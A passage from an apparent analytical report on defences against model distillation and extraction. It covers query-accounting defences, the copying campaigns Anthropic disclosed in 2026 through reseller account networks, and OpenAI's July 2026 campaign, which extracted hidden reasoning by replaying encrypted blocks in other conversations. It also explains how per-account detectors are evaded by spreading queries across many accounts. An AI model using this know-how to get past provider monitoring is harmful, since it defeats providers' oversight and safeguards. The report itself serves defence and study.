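| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 76.1 → 74.2 | 66.7 → 1.0 | 54.5 → 53.5 | 66.7 → 58.4 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 82.4 → 80.7 | 80.8 → 0.5 | 73.1 → 69.9 | 80.8 → 70.2 |
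| Caltech-256 (256 object types) | 86.8 → 83.2 | 83.6 → 0.4 | 73.0 → 69.4 | 83.6 → 72.4 |

If a copier trains on the probabilities QUEEN returns, the copy is no better than random guessing. A copier who uses only the labels loses between 1 and 3.6 points of accuracy. Honest users lose about as much, between 1.7 and 3.7 points, but that figure covers only the top label on a standard test set. The researchers didn't simulate honest customers with their own habits or measure how much the altered probabilities would mislead them.

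Returning only the label to every customer is a much simpler defence and works nearly as well as QUEEN. The best copy is between 1 and 6.3 points more accurate than under QUEEN, and the labels stay correct. Customers who need probabilities lose them, but they can't fully trust the probabilities they get under QUEEN either.

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 gave customers more true answers and made the protected model more accurate, but it also made the copy more accurate. (The paper's concluding sentence on this is backwards.) The paper also gives a formula for choosing the budget. To keep the copy's error above ε, except with probability δ, the provider should give at most ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) true answers, or about 184 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. I would not treat this as a guarantee.

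The inequality behind it gives a number of examples that is enough to measure a model's error rate reliably, but doesn't prove that a copier with fewer examples must end up with a bad model.

QUEEN's total can only rise, so a customer who crosses the threshold for a class stays over it. *D-ADD*, the account-based detector from 2025, avoids this by comparing only queries close together in an account's sequence. It returns a random label when those queries look hostile and resumes normal answers when the customer's queries go back to normal.

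### Three customers

Proof of work can also give harder puzzles to customers who reveal less information than expected, because Dziedzic and colleagues define the gap between the actual and expected totals as an absolute difference. A factory that checks thousands of photographs of one product every day sends queries that are easy for the model, so its total should grow slowly. If its queries revealed half the ordinary amount on the digits model, the printed formula would require about two minutes of work per batch after 5,000 queries. The same effect may appear in the experiments, where one copier of the digits model had a lower total than the ordinary user (2,422 against 2,576) but its puzzles took longer (17.5 seconds against 10.3). A provider could fix this by counting only the amount above the expected total.

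QUEEN is hard on the factory for a different reason. Chen and colleagues motivate the design by observing that copiers' queries spread over all the classes, but the scoring rule keeps a separate total for each class and ignores that spread. All the factory's photographs fall in one class, so it reaches the threshold in a tenth of the queries that a customer spread evenly over ten classes would need. Near-identical photographs would delay this, because overlapping queries add nothing to the total. After that, the factory gets mostly correct labels but false probabilities, and if it uses the probabilities to choose which items a person should inspect, it will choose badly.

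A photo-tagging app whose users upload all kinds of pictures has the opposite problem. Unusual pictures split the panel's votes, so under proof of work the app's total would climb like that of a copier using pictures from another collection. That copier took 40 to 290 times as long. The experiments didn't test this kind of customer, because their ordinary users send only pictures like the training data. Under QUEEN, many of the app's pictures would fall outside every circle and get distorted probabilities from the app's first queries onward.

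A copier can also split the work among 1,000 accounts. The copier in the first table who sent 30,000 pictures from another collection revealed about 3.3 units per query, against 2.8 for an ordinary user. In one account, that adds up to a gap of about 14,500. Spread over 1,000 accounts, each sends 30 queries and ends with a gap of about 15, for which the printed formula sets 1.1 seconds of work instead of 1. Dziedzic and colleagues answer that the copier must still solve a puzzle in every account, which is true, but these puzzles are easy. They also suggest setting the difficulty from each query alone, so that splitting gains nothing, and leave that version to future research. It would remove the budget altogether, and the photo app would have to do the full amount of work for every odd picture.

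QUEEN is no better at handling queries split across many accounts. If each account sends 50 of the 50,000 queries, five per class, its total reaches about 1% of the threshold in the earlier example. QUEEN then never starts returning false probabilities, and only the alterations outside the circles remain. Chen and colleagues leave the problem to systems that detect shared internet addresses. The gap is serious because Anthropic has reported copying campaigns run through many accounts.

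Pooling the totals also has problems. Kesarwani and colleagues designed a search for the group of k customers who together know the most about a model. It adds one customer at a time and tries every remaining candidate at each step, so finding 1,000 accounts among a million would mean training about a billion small trees. Any 1,000 honest customers would also know a lot between them, so finding such a group is no reason to think its members are working together.

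### From labels to free text

Both teams built their defences for classifiers that return a label or a list of probabilities. A provider could just as easily require a puzzle before a chatbot's answer, but estimating how much the answer reveals is harder. Counting votes among models makes sense when there is a fixed list of classes, but two language models can write different sentences that mean the same thing. The provider would also have to train dozens of language models on separate parts of its data. Dziedzic and colleagues also tried estimates based on the protected model's uncertainty, which added almost nothing to the server's time. However, a language model is also uncertain about the next word of a poem, so this measure could give a novelist harder puzzles than someone collecting maths solutions.

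*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) offers a measure of risk for text APIs that accounts for the number of attempts. It measures how hard it is to extract a particular memorised secret from a model, not how hard it is to copy the model's abilities.

QUEEN carries over to text less well than proof of work does, because it needs a cluster for each class to score a query and a list of probabilities to falsify. *DOGe* (2025) points out that defences don't apply to a copier that trains on the text alone if they assume it imitates the model's probabilities. The nearest evidence in QUEEN's own results is for copies trained on labels, where the defence made little difference. A choice among ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information and a worked solution to a maths problem carries far more, so a copier training on text needs fewer answers and a budget has less time to take effect.

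As of early December 2026, no published paper appears to have adapted either design to text answers. The closest extension covers encoders, which return a list of numbers. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak et al., 2023) divides the space of possible outputs into buckets and tracks how many each customer has filled. A customer with one task fills few. The system adds random noise that grows exponentially with the share filled, from slight at first to severe once most are full. It also scrambles the numbers differently for each account, for example by shuffling their order, so that a copier can't simply combine answers from several accounts. This has no obvious equivalent for text, since a customer can't use a shuffled sentence.

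Research on text has instead mostly studied defenses that alter each reply regardless of what the customer asked before. *DistillGuard* (2026), for instance, tests paraphrasing replies, shortening them and occasionally making them wrong.

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, address copiers who use many accounts, whom they say QUEEN and similar defences fail to stop. Language models choose words partly at random, and the method controls that randomness. The provider sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts how often each account has asked about each group. Two accounts that ask their fifth question in the same group get the same random numbers, and so tend to get similar answers. A copier with 1,000 accounts therefore collects many near-duplicates, but answers within each account vary as usual, so an honest customer with one account sees no change.

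Diao and colleagues tested this by training small models on a large model's answers to ten phrasings of each question. Ordinary answers raised one small model's score on school maths problems from 43.6% to 73.4%, while the controlled answers raised it only to 62.7%. Across five such tests, the method removed between 19% and 44% of the improvement. They expect it to work less well when a copier's questions cover many subjects, because fewer of the questions share a group. The method also affects honest research teams that send similar prompts from many accounts, so Diao and colleagues recommend that providers give those teams separate access.

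## Anthropic's account bans and the proxy networks disclosed in 2026

A defence that counts each account's usage separately can miss a copier who spreads the work over thousands of accounts. Anthropic published several such cases in 2026. The first appeared on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and a reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

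### The three campaigns

MiniMax collected most of the exchanges, over 13 million. It wanted Claude's skill at using other programs as tools and at agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. Anthropic identified MiniMax from its infrastructure and from request metadata, the technical details sent with each request. It then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap.

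Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An operator who can switch that fast would lose little time if a provider restricted only one model. The switch alone wouldn't prove copying, since honest developers also try new models on the first day.

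Moonshot collected over 3.4 million exchanges on a wider range of skills, including coding, data analysis, computer vision and computer use. It used hundreds of accounts of different types, which reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic found that this variety made the coordination harder to spot. Metadata from the campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Later in the campaign, Moonshot concentrated on reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces.

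DeepSeek collected over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that it could act as a reward model, which scores a student model's attempts during training. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe versions of sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic thought this was load balancing, which spreads requests across accounts so that none is overloaded or conspicuous. Anthropic traced the accounts to particular researchers.

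A provider that ranked these campaigns by volume would have dealt with DeepSeek last, although DeepSeek was collecting written-out reasoning, which Anthropic considers the most valuable data for distillers.

### How little each account did

The 16 million exchanges went through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. If each reply were 2,000 tokens long, the average account's output would cost about $13 at the illustrative price used earlier, far below the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. The average account would also fill less than half of the 1,500-query window that the June 2026 detector scores by default.

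In a later case, according to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. It also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or under six a day, and someone who uses a chatbot at work could easily send more.

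Pooling these accounts would give a detector 200 full windows, but the requests might still look ordinary. They came from real people who thought they were using Kimi, so they would look much more like honest traffic than prompts written to collect training data would.

Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has reported to Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. It described the campaign in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, the day before a Senate Banking Committee hearing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, targeting software engineering, agentic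 reasoning and long tasks. In September, Anthropic raised its count to over 151 million exchanges for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

The averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's figures. The row for Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, is based on the assumption that its 273 accounts carried all the exchanges shown. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns in the first row lasted.

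| Campaign | Days | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | not given | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | unknown |
| Alibaba, to 5 June | 45 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 10 | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
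| Xiaomi, March and April | 20 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Zhipu, June | 10 | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |

If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed almost 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500, which would have made the campaign more expensive. The limit would not have affected Moonshot's relay if its average use per account is representative. Some honest customers would have reached the limit quickly, since a program that writes code can make dozens of requests for one task.

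Use was uneven, which the averages don't show. In the campaign disclosed in February, Moonshot had only hundreds of accounts, so they averaged at least 3,400 requests each, about five times the overall figure. Moonshot's later relay may also have depended on a few busy accounts. If a tenth of its accounts had sent 90% of the requests, those 538 accounts would have sent about 50 a day each and the others fewer than one. Limits on individual accounts might then slow part of a campaign, but even 50 requests a day is normal for a developer.

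### The resellers behind the accounts

The accused companies often bought access from proxy resellers, known in the trade as transfer stations, instead of opening accounts themselves. Anthropic calls the resellers' networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each banned one. The networks spread traffic across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers.

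*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the market behind these networks, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers or let Chinese customers pay by local methods. When a provider asks for identity documents, intermediaries forge them. If that fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the check in person. Verification therefore makes each account more expensive, but determined resellers can still get through.

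The resellers' customers include university professors, students, software developers and hobbyists in China, as well as copiers. Resellers can charge as much as 70% to 90% less than the official prices, partly because they collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several people, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers as training data, so people who use a reseller's Claude for ordinary tasks may be supplying a copier without knowing it.

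Anthropic found two variations on this trade. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Banning SenseTime's own accounts would not have stopped it from getting those transcripts. MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company that didn't disclose the connection. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic took as evidence that it was meant to collect training data.

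### Acting on a whole network

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. A provider can do this by treating each detail that two accounts share as a link and looking for groups of accounts with many links. The most useful details are those that are hard for an operator to vary.

An operator with thousands of accounts needs many payment cards and may reuse some of them, but a consultancy may also pay for several clients' accounts with one card. Coordinated timing can reveal a program dividing up a queue of work, though honest companies also schedule large jobs for the same hour of the night. Metadata can show that requests came from the same network or software, but colleagues in one office also share these.

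Repeated prompts can link accounts that have nothing else in common. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst. A single customer could send it for legitimate reasons, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In Alibaba's case, all 3,500 accounts used one fixed prompt to extract reasoning, which let Anthropic attribute them to a single campaign, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). But a popular coding tool also sends the same built-in instructions for thousands of unrelated users, so the provider has to know which prompts come from ordinary software.

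One link between accounts isn't enough to justify suspending them. Suppose 300 people at a university reach the API through the same internet address, and a copier runs 12 of the accounts. If the provider suspends every account at that address, 4% of the suspensions are correct. If it suspends only the accounts that also share a payment card and a prompt template, it might catch all 12 copying accounts and one honest colleague. About 92% of the suspensions would then be correct, just above the 91% needed to justify a suspension in the earlier example.

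Linking accounts by shared details can also group unrelated customers. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares an address with a third, software that merges all linked accounts will put the first and third in the same group. A university's address or a large reseller's servers could bring thousands of honest customers into a group. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring each account to have several links to the core of the group.

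A reseller's honest customers are harder to protect, because the provider sees only the reseller's accounts. One account that Anthropic investigated over virus research turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages within days. Closing a relay cuts off all its users, many of whom break Anthropic's regional rules even if they aren't copying anything. Anthropic can therefore close an account for its location or false identity without deciding whether anyone used it to train a model. That makes closures easier to justify, but it also makes the number of closed accounts a poor measure of how much copying Anthropic caught.

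Resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals, so a provider that suspends every organisation in a network may shut down a business whose key was stolen. Cancelling the stolen key and letting its owner create a new one would do less harm, although this takes time.

A provider may have less evidence when customers use its models through a cloud platform. A company that buys Claude this way normally pays the platform, so Anthropic may need the platform's help to see who shares a payment method. Some services also promise not to store customers' prompts, so the provider can't compare them. In another case, involving virus research, a platform for scientists used such a service to hide what its users were asking. A provider can hardly block an entire cloud platform because one of its customers is copying a model.

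Anthropic shares technical indicators with cloud providers, the authorities and other AI developers. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have agreed to exchange information about distillation attempts, though Anthropic thinks antitrust rules hinder this. Sharing makes it harder for a network to use all three providers at once. But an honest customer could also lose access to all three because of one company's mistake, unless each company checks the evidence itself.

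In February Anthropic also tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, but it didn't describe the new checks. Many of the honest customers with the fewest documents to show also use these routes. Anthropic introduced more controls between August and October, including some that tighten in steps.

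### What operators did after a ban

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Accounts in both pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies can hire the same reseller. Banning one network can therefore disrupt several companies copying the model, but a shared network is weak evidence of which company sent a particular request.

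In May, Anthropic banned all accounts associated with the platform for virus researchers and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The platform's operator regained access just as quickly, within days, and within weeks it was working through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its users could still reach Claude through partners that didn't store prompts. These users weren't copying Claude, but resellers whose customers are copying it can use the same methods.

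Alibaba's campaign appears to have continued after Anthropic exposed it. Anthropic's September count is about 122 million exchanges higher than the one in its June letter. The extra exchanges either took place after 5 June or were missed in the first count. If they all came between 6 June and the end of July, they averaged about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate up to 5 June. If many of them were earlier, Anthropic had missed most of the campaign when it wrote to the senators. In either case, we can't tell how much more Alibaba would have collected without the bans, because Anthropic hasn't published daily figures or the dates it closed each pool.

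A ban can still help if it interrupts the copier and makes the operator pay for new accounts. To measure that benefit, Anthropic would need to show how long each interruption lasted and what the replacement accounts cost. Anthropic has also seen copiers change models. Zhipu gave up on Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

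### Google's campaign of 100,000 prompts

On 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's disclosure, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a smaller campaign. Someone sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts to make it reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google concluded that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

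The number of prompts would have been a weak clue, since honest customers also send requests in bulk. An instruction telling Gemini to keep its reasoning in the user's main language was more distinctive, but it also has an honest use, since a developer with Korean customers might want an explanation they can read.

Google says its systems detected the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It apparently didn't stop the prompts at once, since it counted over 100,000 of them. Withholding the traces would have made the campaign less useful without a ban, and an honest customer who sent the same instruction would have lost only the hidden reasoning. Google hasn't published how much useful material still got through. It also says it has defences that can make a student model perform worse, which is a different kind of restriction.

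Google didn't name the sender or say how many accounts were used, so outsiders can't calculate a per-account average to compare with Anthropic's cases. Google (2026) attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies around the world and said it had disabled the accounts involved. Also in February, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

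### The replies, and what outsiders can check

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to slow China's progress. Anthropic also named SenseTime in its September report.

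China's government has replied several times. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. A foreign ministry spokesperson answered that China's progress came from self-reliance (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. None of the companies responded to requests for comment, according to Bloomberg's *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

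China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless and without legal basis, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The foreign ministry also objected to unfounded accusations, though its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she hadn't read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

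Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique. The dispute is over whether these companies used false identities and hidden resellers to do it without permission. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as a whole, calling them baseless in the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The reported statement didn't address the accounts, the payment methods or the number of exchanges. That omission doesn't make Anthropic's claims true, and the ministry has a point about evidence, since outsiders have very little material with which to judge them.

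Readers can check the arithmetic and compare the totals Anthropic published at different times, but they can't check the attribution. Anthropic says it had high confidence in naming the three companies in February, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it didn't name the partners. It published an approximation of one prompt but no logs, and it withheld the dates it compared with MiniMax's roadmap. In the September report, Anthropic listed web domains and a network address for a network of fraudulent dating apps, which other companies can look for in their own records, but it gave no such list for the distillation campaigns.

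The US agencies' advisory gives Anthropic's claims some support, and AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) described it as more detailed than earlier American accusations. But it may not be independent confirmation, since Anthropic was already sharing its indicators with the authorities in February. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the claims, as its June letter asked Congress to penalise the Chinese developers and close loopholes that give them access to advanced American chips. Companies often have good evidence for claims that serve their interests, but an auditor with access to the logs could settle much more of this than further company statements.

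The auditor could also examine how the bans affected honest customers. Anthropic's reports on these campaigns don't include the number of accounts it closed by mistake or reopened on appeal.

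## OpenAI's response to the July 2026 surge in reasoning-extraction requests

In July 2026 OpenAI faced a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, in which each user sent even fewer requests than the accounts in Anthropic's cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the earliest activity it observed to the first week of July. According to The Tribune, the activity began on 1 July and stayed low at first. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It traced related prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July.

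Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, instead reports that the number of suspicious users climbed to 15,000 by 28 July, which would mean the campaign nearly quadrupled while OpenAI was trying to stop it. The Tribune's account, in which OpenAI looked further and found more users, is probably right because it follows the wording of OpenAI's post more closely.

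The operators exploited the encrypted blocks in which a customer's software holds the reasoning traces, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its stored conversations. Some copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out its contents. OpenAI told other developers that their models had the same weakness. In a September report, Anthropic accused Moonshot of doing much the same to Claude, according to Tom's Hardware.

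OpenAI also attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it didn't know whether all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. In July, Moonshot had denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

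### What could trigger a response at four requests per user

The average user sent about four requests in two days. Any limit on individual accounts low enough to stop that would also have stopped nearly everyone else. A running total of what each customer has learned, as in proof of work or QUEEN, would have stayed close to zero. OpenAI counted users, and several users can share one organisation's billing account, but limiting organisations instead would not have helped much. Even if all 4,000 users had belonged to just 40 organisations, each organisation would have sent about 400 requests in two days, which is ordinary for a small business.

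Pooling all the traffic wouldn't have been enough either. The 16,000 requests would fill about ten of the June 2026 detector's 1,500-query windows, but only if OpenAI already knew which requests to put in them. The detector caught 59% of windows at a 5% share. The 16,000 requests would have reached that share of unsorted traffic only if OpenAI had handled no more than 320,000 requests in those two days, and it almost certainly handled far more.

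The remaining possible signal is the content of the requests. OpenAI has described its signal only as an extraction pattern, but the extraction method suggests what that pattern might contain. Legitimate programs rarely submit reasoning from one conversation in another, and they are even less likely to ask the model to copy it out. The server could also look for long passages that appear in both the hidden reasoning and the reply, since it has to decrypt the reasoning block before the model can use it and so briefly holds both texts.

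A signal like this can justify blocking a single request, but the provider also needs to know how often honest customers trigger it before suspending accounts. Suppose 50 honest requests a day match the pattern by accident, perhaps because a developer is testing software that merges old conversations. If the campaign sends 30 requests a day in early July, only 38% of the matches are hostile, which is enough for closer logging and perhaps a small check. On 24 July the campaign sends 8,000, which makes the same signal far more reliable because more than 99% of the matches are hostile.

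Precision is slightly lower for accounts. If every accidental match came from a different customer, a rule banning everyone who matched on 24 or 25 July would ban 4,000 hostile users and 100 honest ones. That is about 98% precision, above the 91% needed for a suspension in the earlier example. A copier could avoid causing a surge by staying at 30 requests a day, but would then need almost a year and a half to send 16,000.

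OpenAI's published evidence against the other 11,000 or so users in the cluster is weaker. It connected them through related prompt patterns, which unrelated people can share, as in Anthropic's cases. If one in twenty was honest, the response would have caught about 550 honest users. OpenAI calls the accounts it acted against fraudulent, so it may also have had evidence from sign-up records.

It isn't clear when OpenAI noticed the campaign. Johnson writes that the company first spotted low-level activity on 1 July, but OpenAI's phrase, "earliest observed activity", could also describe activity it found later by searching old logs after the surge. OpenAI may have watched the campaign for over three weeks before acting, perhaps to learn which accounts belonged together, or it may have missed three weeks of small-scale extraction. Either way, it acted within about four days of the surge.

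### Which measures affect every customer

OpenAI announced several measures in September and added more in November with two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The table sorts the measures by whom they affect. OpenAI didn't publish this breakdown, so the last two columns are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Announced | Who is affected | What an honest customer might notice |
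|---|---|---|---|
| Bans and restrictions on accounts | September | Suspects | Nothing, unless OpenAI flags them by mistake |
| Stricter sign-up | September | New customers | Extra steps when opening an account |
| Wider monitoring for related networks | September | Everyone, invisibly | Nothing, though OpenAI may examine more of their traffic |
| Checks that hold back streamed output | September | Everyone who streams replies | A short delay, or a reply that stops |
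| Separation of reasoning data | September | Everyone | Lost reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation |
| Work with third-party providers | September | Suspects who use those providers | Nothing, unless their provider closes an account by mistake |
| Reasoning tied to its conversation | November | Everyone using GPT-6.2 | Lost reasoning after editing an earlier message |
| Classifiers on requests, replies and tool use | November | Everyone, though only flagged content is blocked | An occasional blocked request |

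Many applications stream replies, showing the text while the model is still writing it. Checking the finished reply is too late, because the customer already has the text. OpenAI therefore added checks that detect and hold back streamed output that might expose reasoning. This requires the server to release text slightly after the model writes it. If the model writes 100 tokens a second and the check needs 200 at a time, every customer waits two more seconds for the first words, including those not under suspicion. A smaller batch shortens the wait but leaves less text to check.

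OpenAI can keep each user's reasoning data separate without having to suspect anyone. A provider can record the owner inside each encrypted block and have its servers refuse to open the block for anyone else. This check applies from a user's first request, so operators can't get around it by spreading the work over 4,000 users.

This change also protects honest customers. According to Tom's Hardware, anyone who had obtained another user's encrypted block could once submit it again and learn its contents, until OpenAI blocked this route. A model's reasoning about a contract or a patient can repeat confidential details, so before the fix, a company that leaked its stored reasoning blocks might have exposed those details despite the encryption.

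The November change goes further by tying GPT-6.2's reasoning to the messages that came before it. If a user or program edits an earlier message, the API drops all the reasoning that followed, and the conversation can continue only without it (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). According to OKdiario, older models with weaker protections can no longer read GPT-6.2's reasoning.

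Honest developers often edit conversation histories to save money by shortening old messages, to remove a customer's name, or to let a user correct a typo. Some also start a task on an expensive model and finish it on a cheaper one. All of them may now get somewhat worse answers or pay for the model to repeat its reasoning. A developer can avoid most of this by adding a correction as a new message instead of editing the old one, but that doesn't help with removing a name.

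The classifiers, models that sort content into allowed and suspicious, also check the data that a model passes to other software when it uses a tool. O’Shei says they stop the model from writing its hidden steps into a tool call, which the customer's program can read. This appears to meet the need OpenAI described in September for more checks against attacks through tools. The classifiers could also flag a legitimate program that asks the model to record a detailed plan in a notes file.

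By working with third-party providers, OpenAI can reach operators who send their traffic through other companies' services. But in September it still had to make sure that versions of its models hosted by partners had the same protections as its own products. Until a provider does that, someone it has locked out can try again through a partner's service. An honest customer of the partner who is restricted may not know which company to appeal to.

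Few of these measures tighten in steps. The Tribune says OpenAI "banned or restricted" accounts, but published reports don't explain why some users were restricted and others banned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a graduated control for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. That control is meant for dangerous uses such as hacking. OpenAI also has warnings and verification for flagged customers.

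### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI gave no success rate for the July campaign, saying only that the attempts did not necessarily succeed. It also did not name the models the operators targeted or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. If each request yielded at most one trace, the operators got no more than 16,000 from the two busiest days, a small number compared with the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The Frontier Model Forum notes that both the number of outputs and the computing power available for training matter.

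OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Security is a good reason to keep detection signals private, but a weaker reason to withhold the success rate, which the operators already know. Publishing the number of accounts reopened on appeal would tell the operators little and help outsiders judge the response.

The disruption may also have been temporary. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI detected several unauthorised distillation campaigns in 2026, and its weekly enforcement actions increased significantly over the summer. Those actions covered between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week, so the July cluster of 15,000 users was within the ordinary weekly range. The increase could be due to more copying, better detection or a looser threshold, and the totals alone can't show which.

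### The November test

On 20 November, three days after releasing the two GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI published results from an internal test of their protections. It used automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks another to find its weak points. The test was adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusted its approach to the system's responses. It was also black-box, meaning that the attacker saw only what a customer would see, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI used six attacker models and pooled their results.

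The attackers tried to extract the reasoning behind an earlier request or the current one. The success rate is the share of attempts that recovered protected reasoning. The last column shows roughly how many requests it would take to collect 16,000 traces at the average rates, with one trace per successful request.

| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Requests needed for 16,000 traces |
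|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 30,000 → 8 million |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 70,000 → 1.8 million |

A copier can choose whichever target is easier, and the best success rate available to one fell 60-fold, from 54.0% on the old system to 0.9% on the new one. The headline result is a larger, 270-fold reduction, from 54.0% to 0.2%. At four requests per user, 1.8 million requests would take more than 440,000 users. About 110 attempts would also fail for each one that succeeded, giving OpenAI many more chances to notice the campaign.

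This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same small chance of success. If most of the successes came from one trick that works nearly every time, a copier who found it would need little more than 16,000 requests until OpenAI blocked it. The 0.2% average across the six attacker models could hide a similar problem, because it would be the same if five of them always failed and one succeeded 1.2% of the time.

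OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the results don't show which change had the greater effect. It had trained the new model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still explaining its answers to people who ask for legitimate reasons. It had also added classifiers and the limits on reusing reasoning. OKdiario reports that OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. A published test of the old model with the new safeguards would show customers who don't want to change models how well those safeguards protect the model they have.

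### What the test shows about live extraction

The test is good evidence that OpenAI closed the weaknesses its attackers knew how to find. An adaptive attacker is a much harder test than a fixed list of old attacks, because a developer can train a model to refuse the attacks on the list without making it any safer against new ones.

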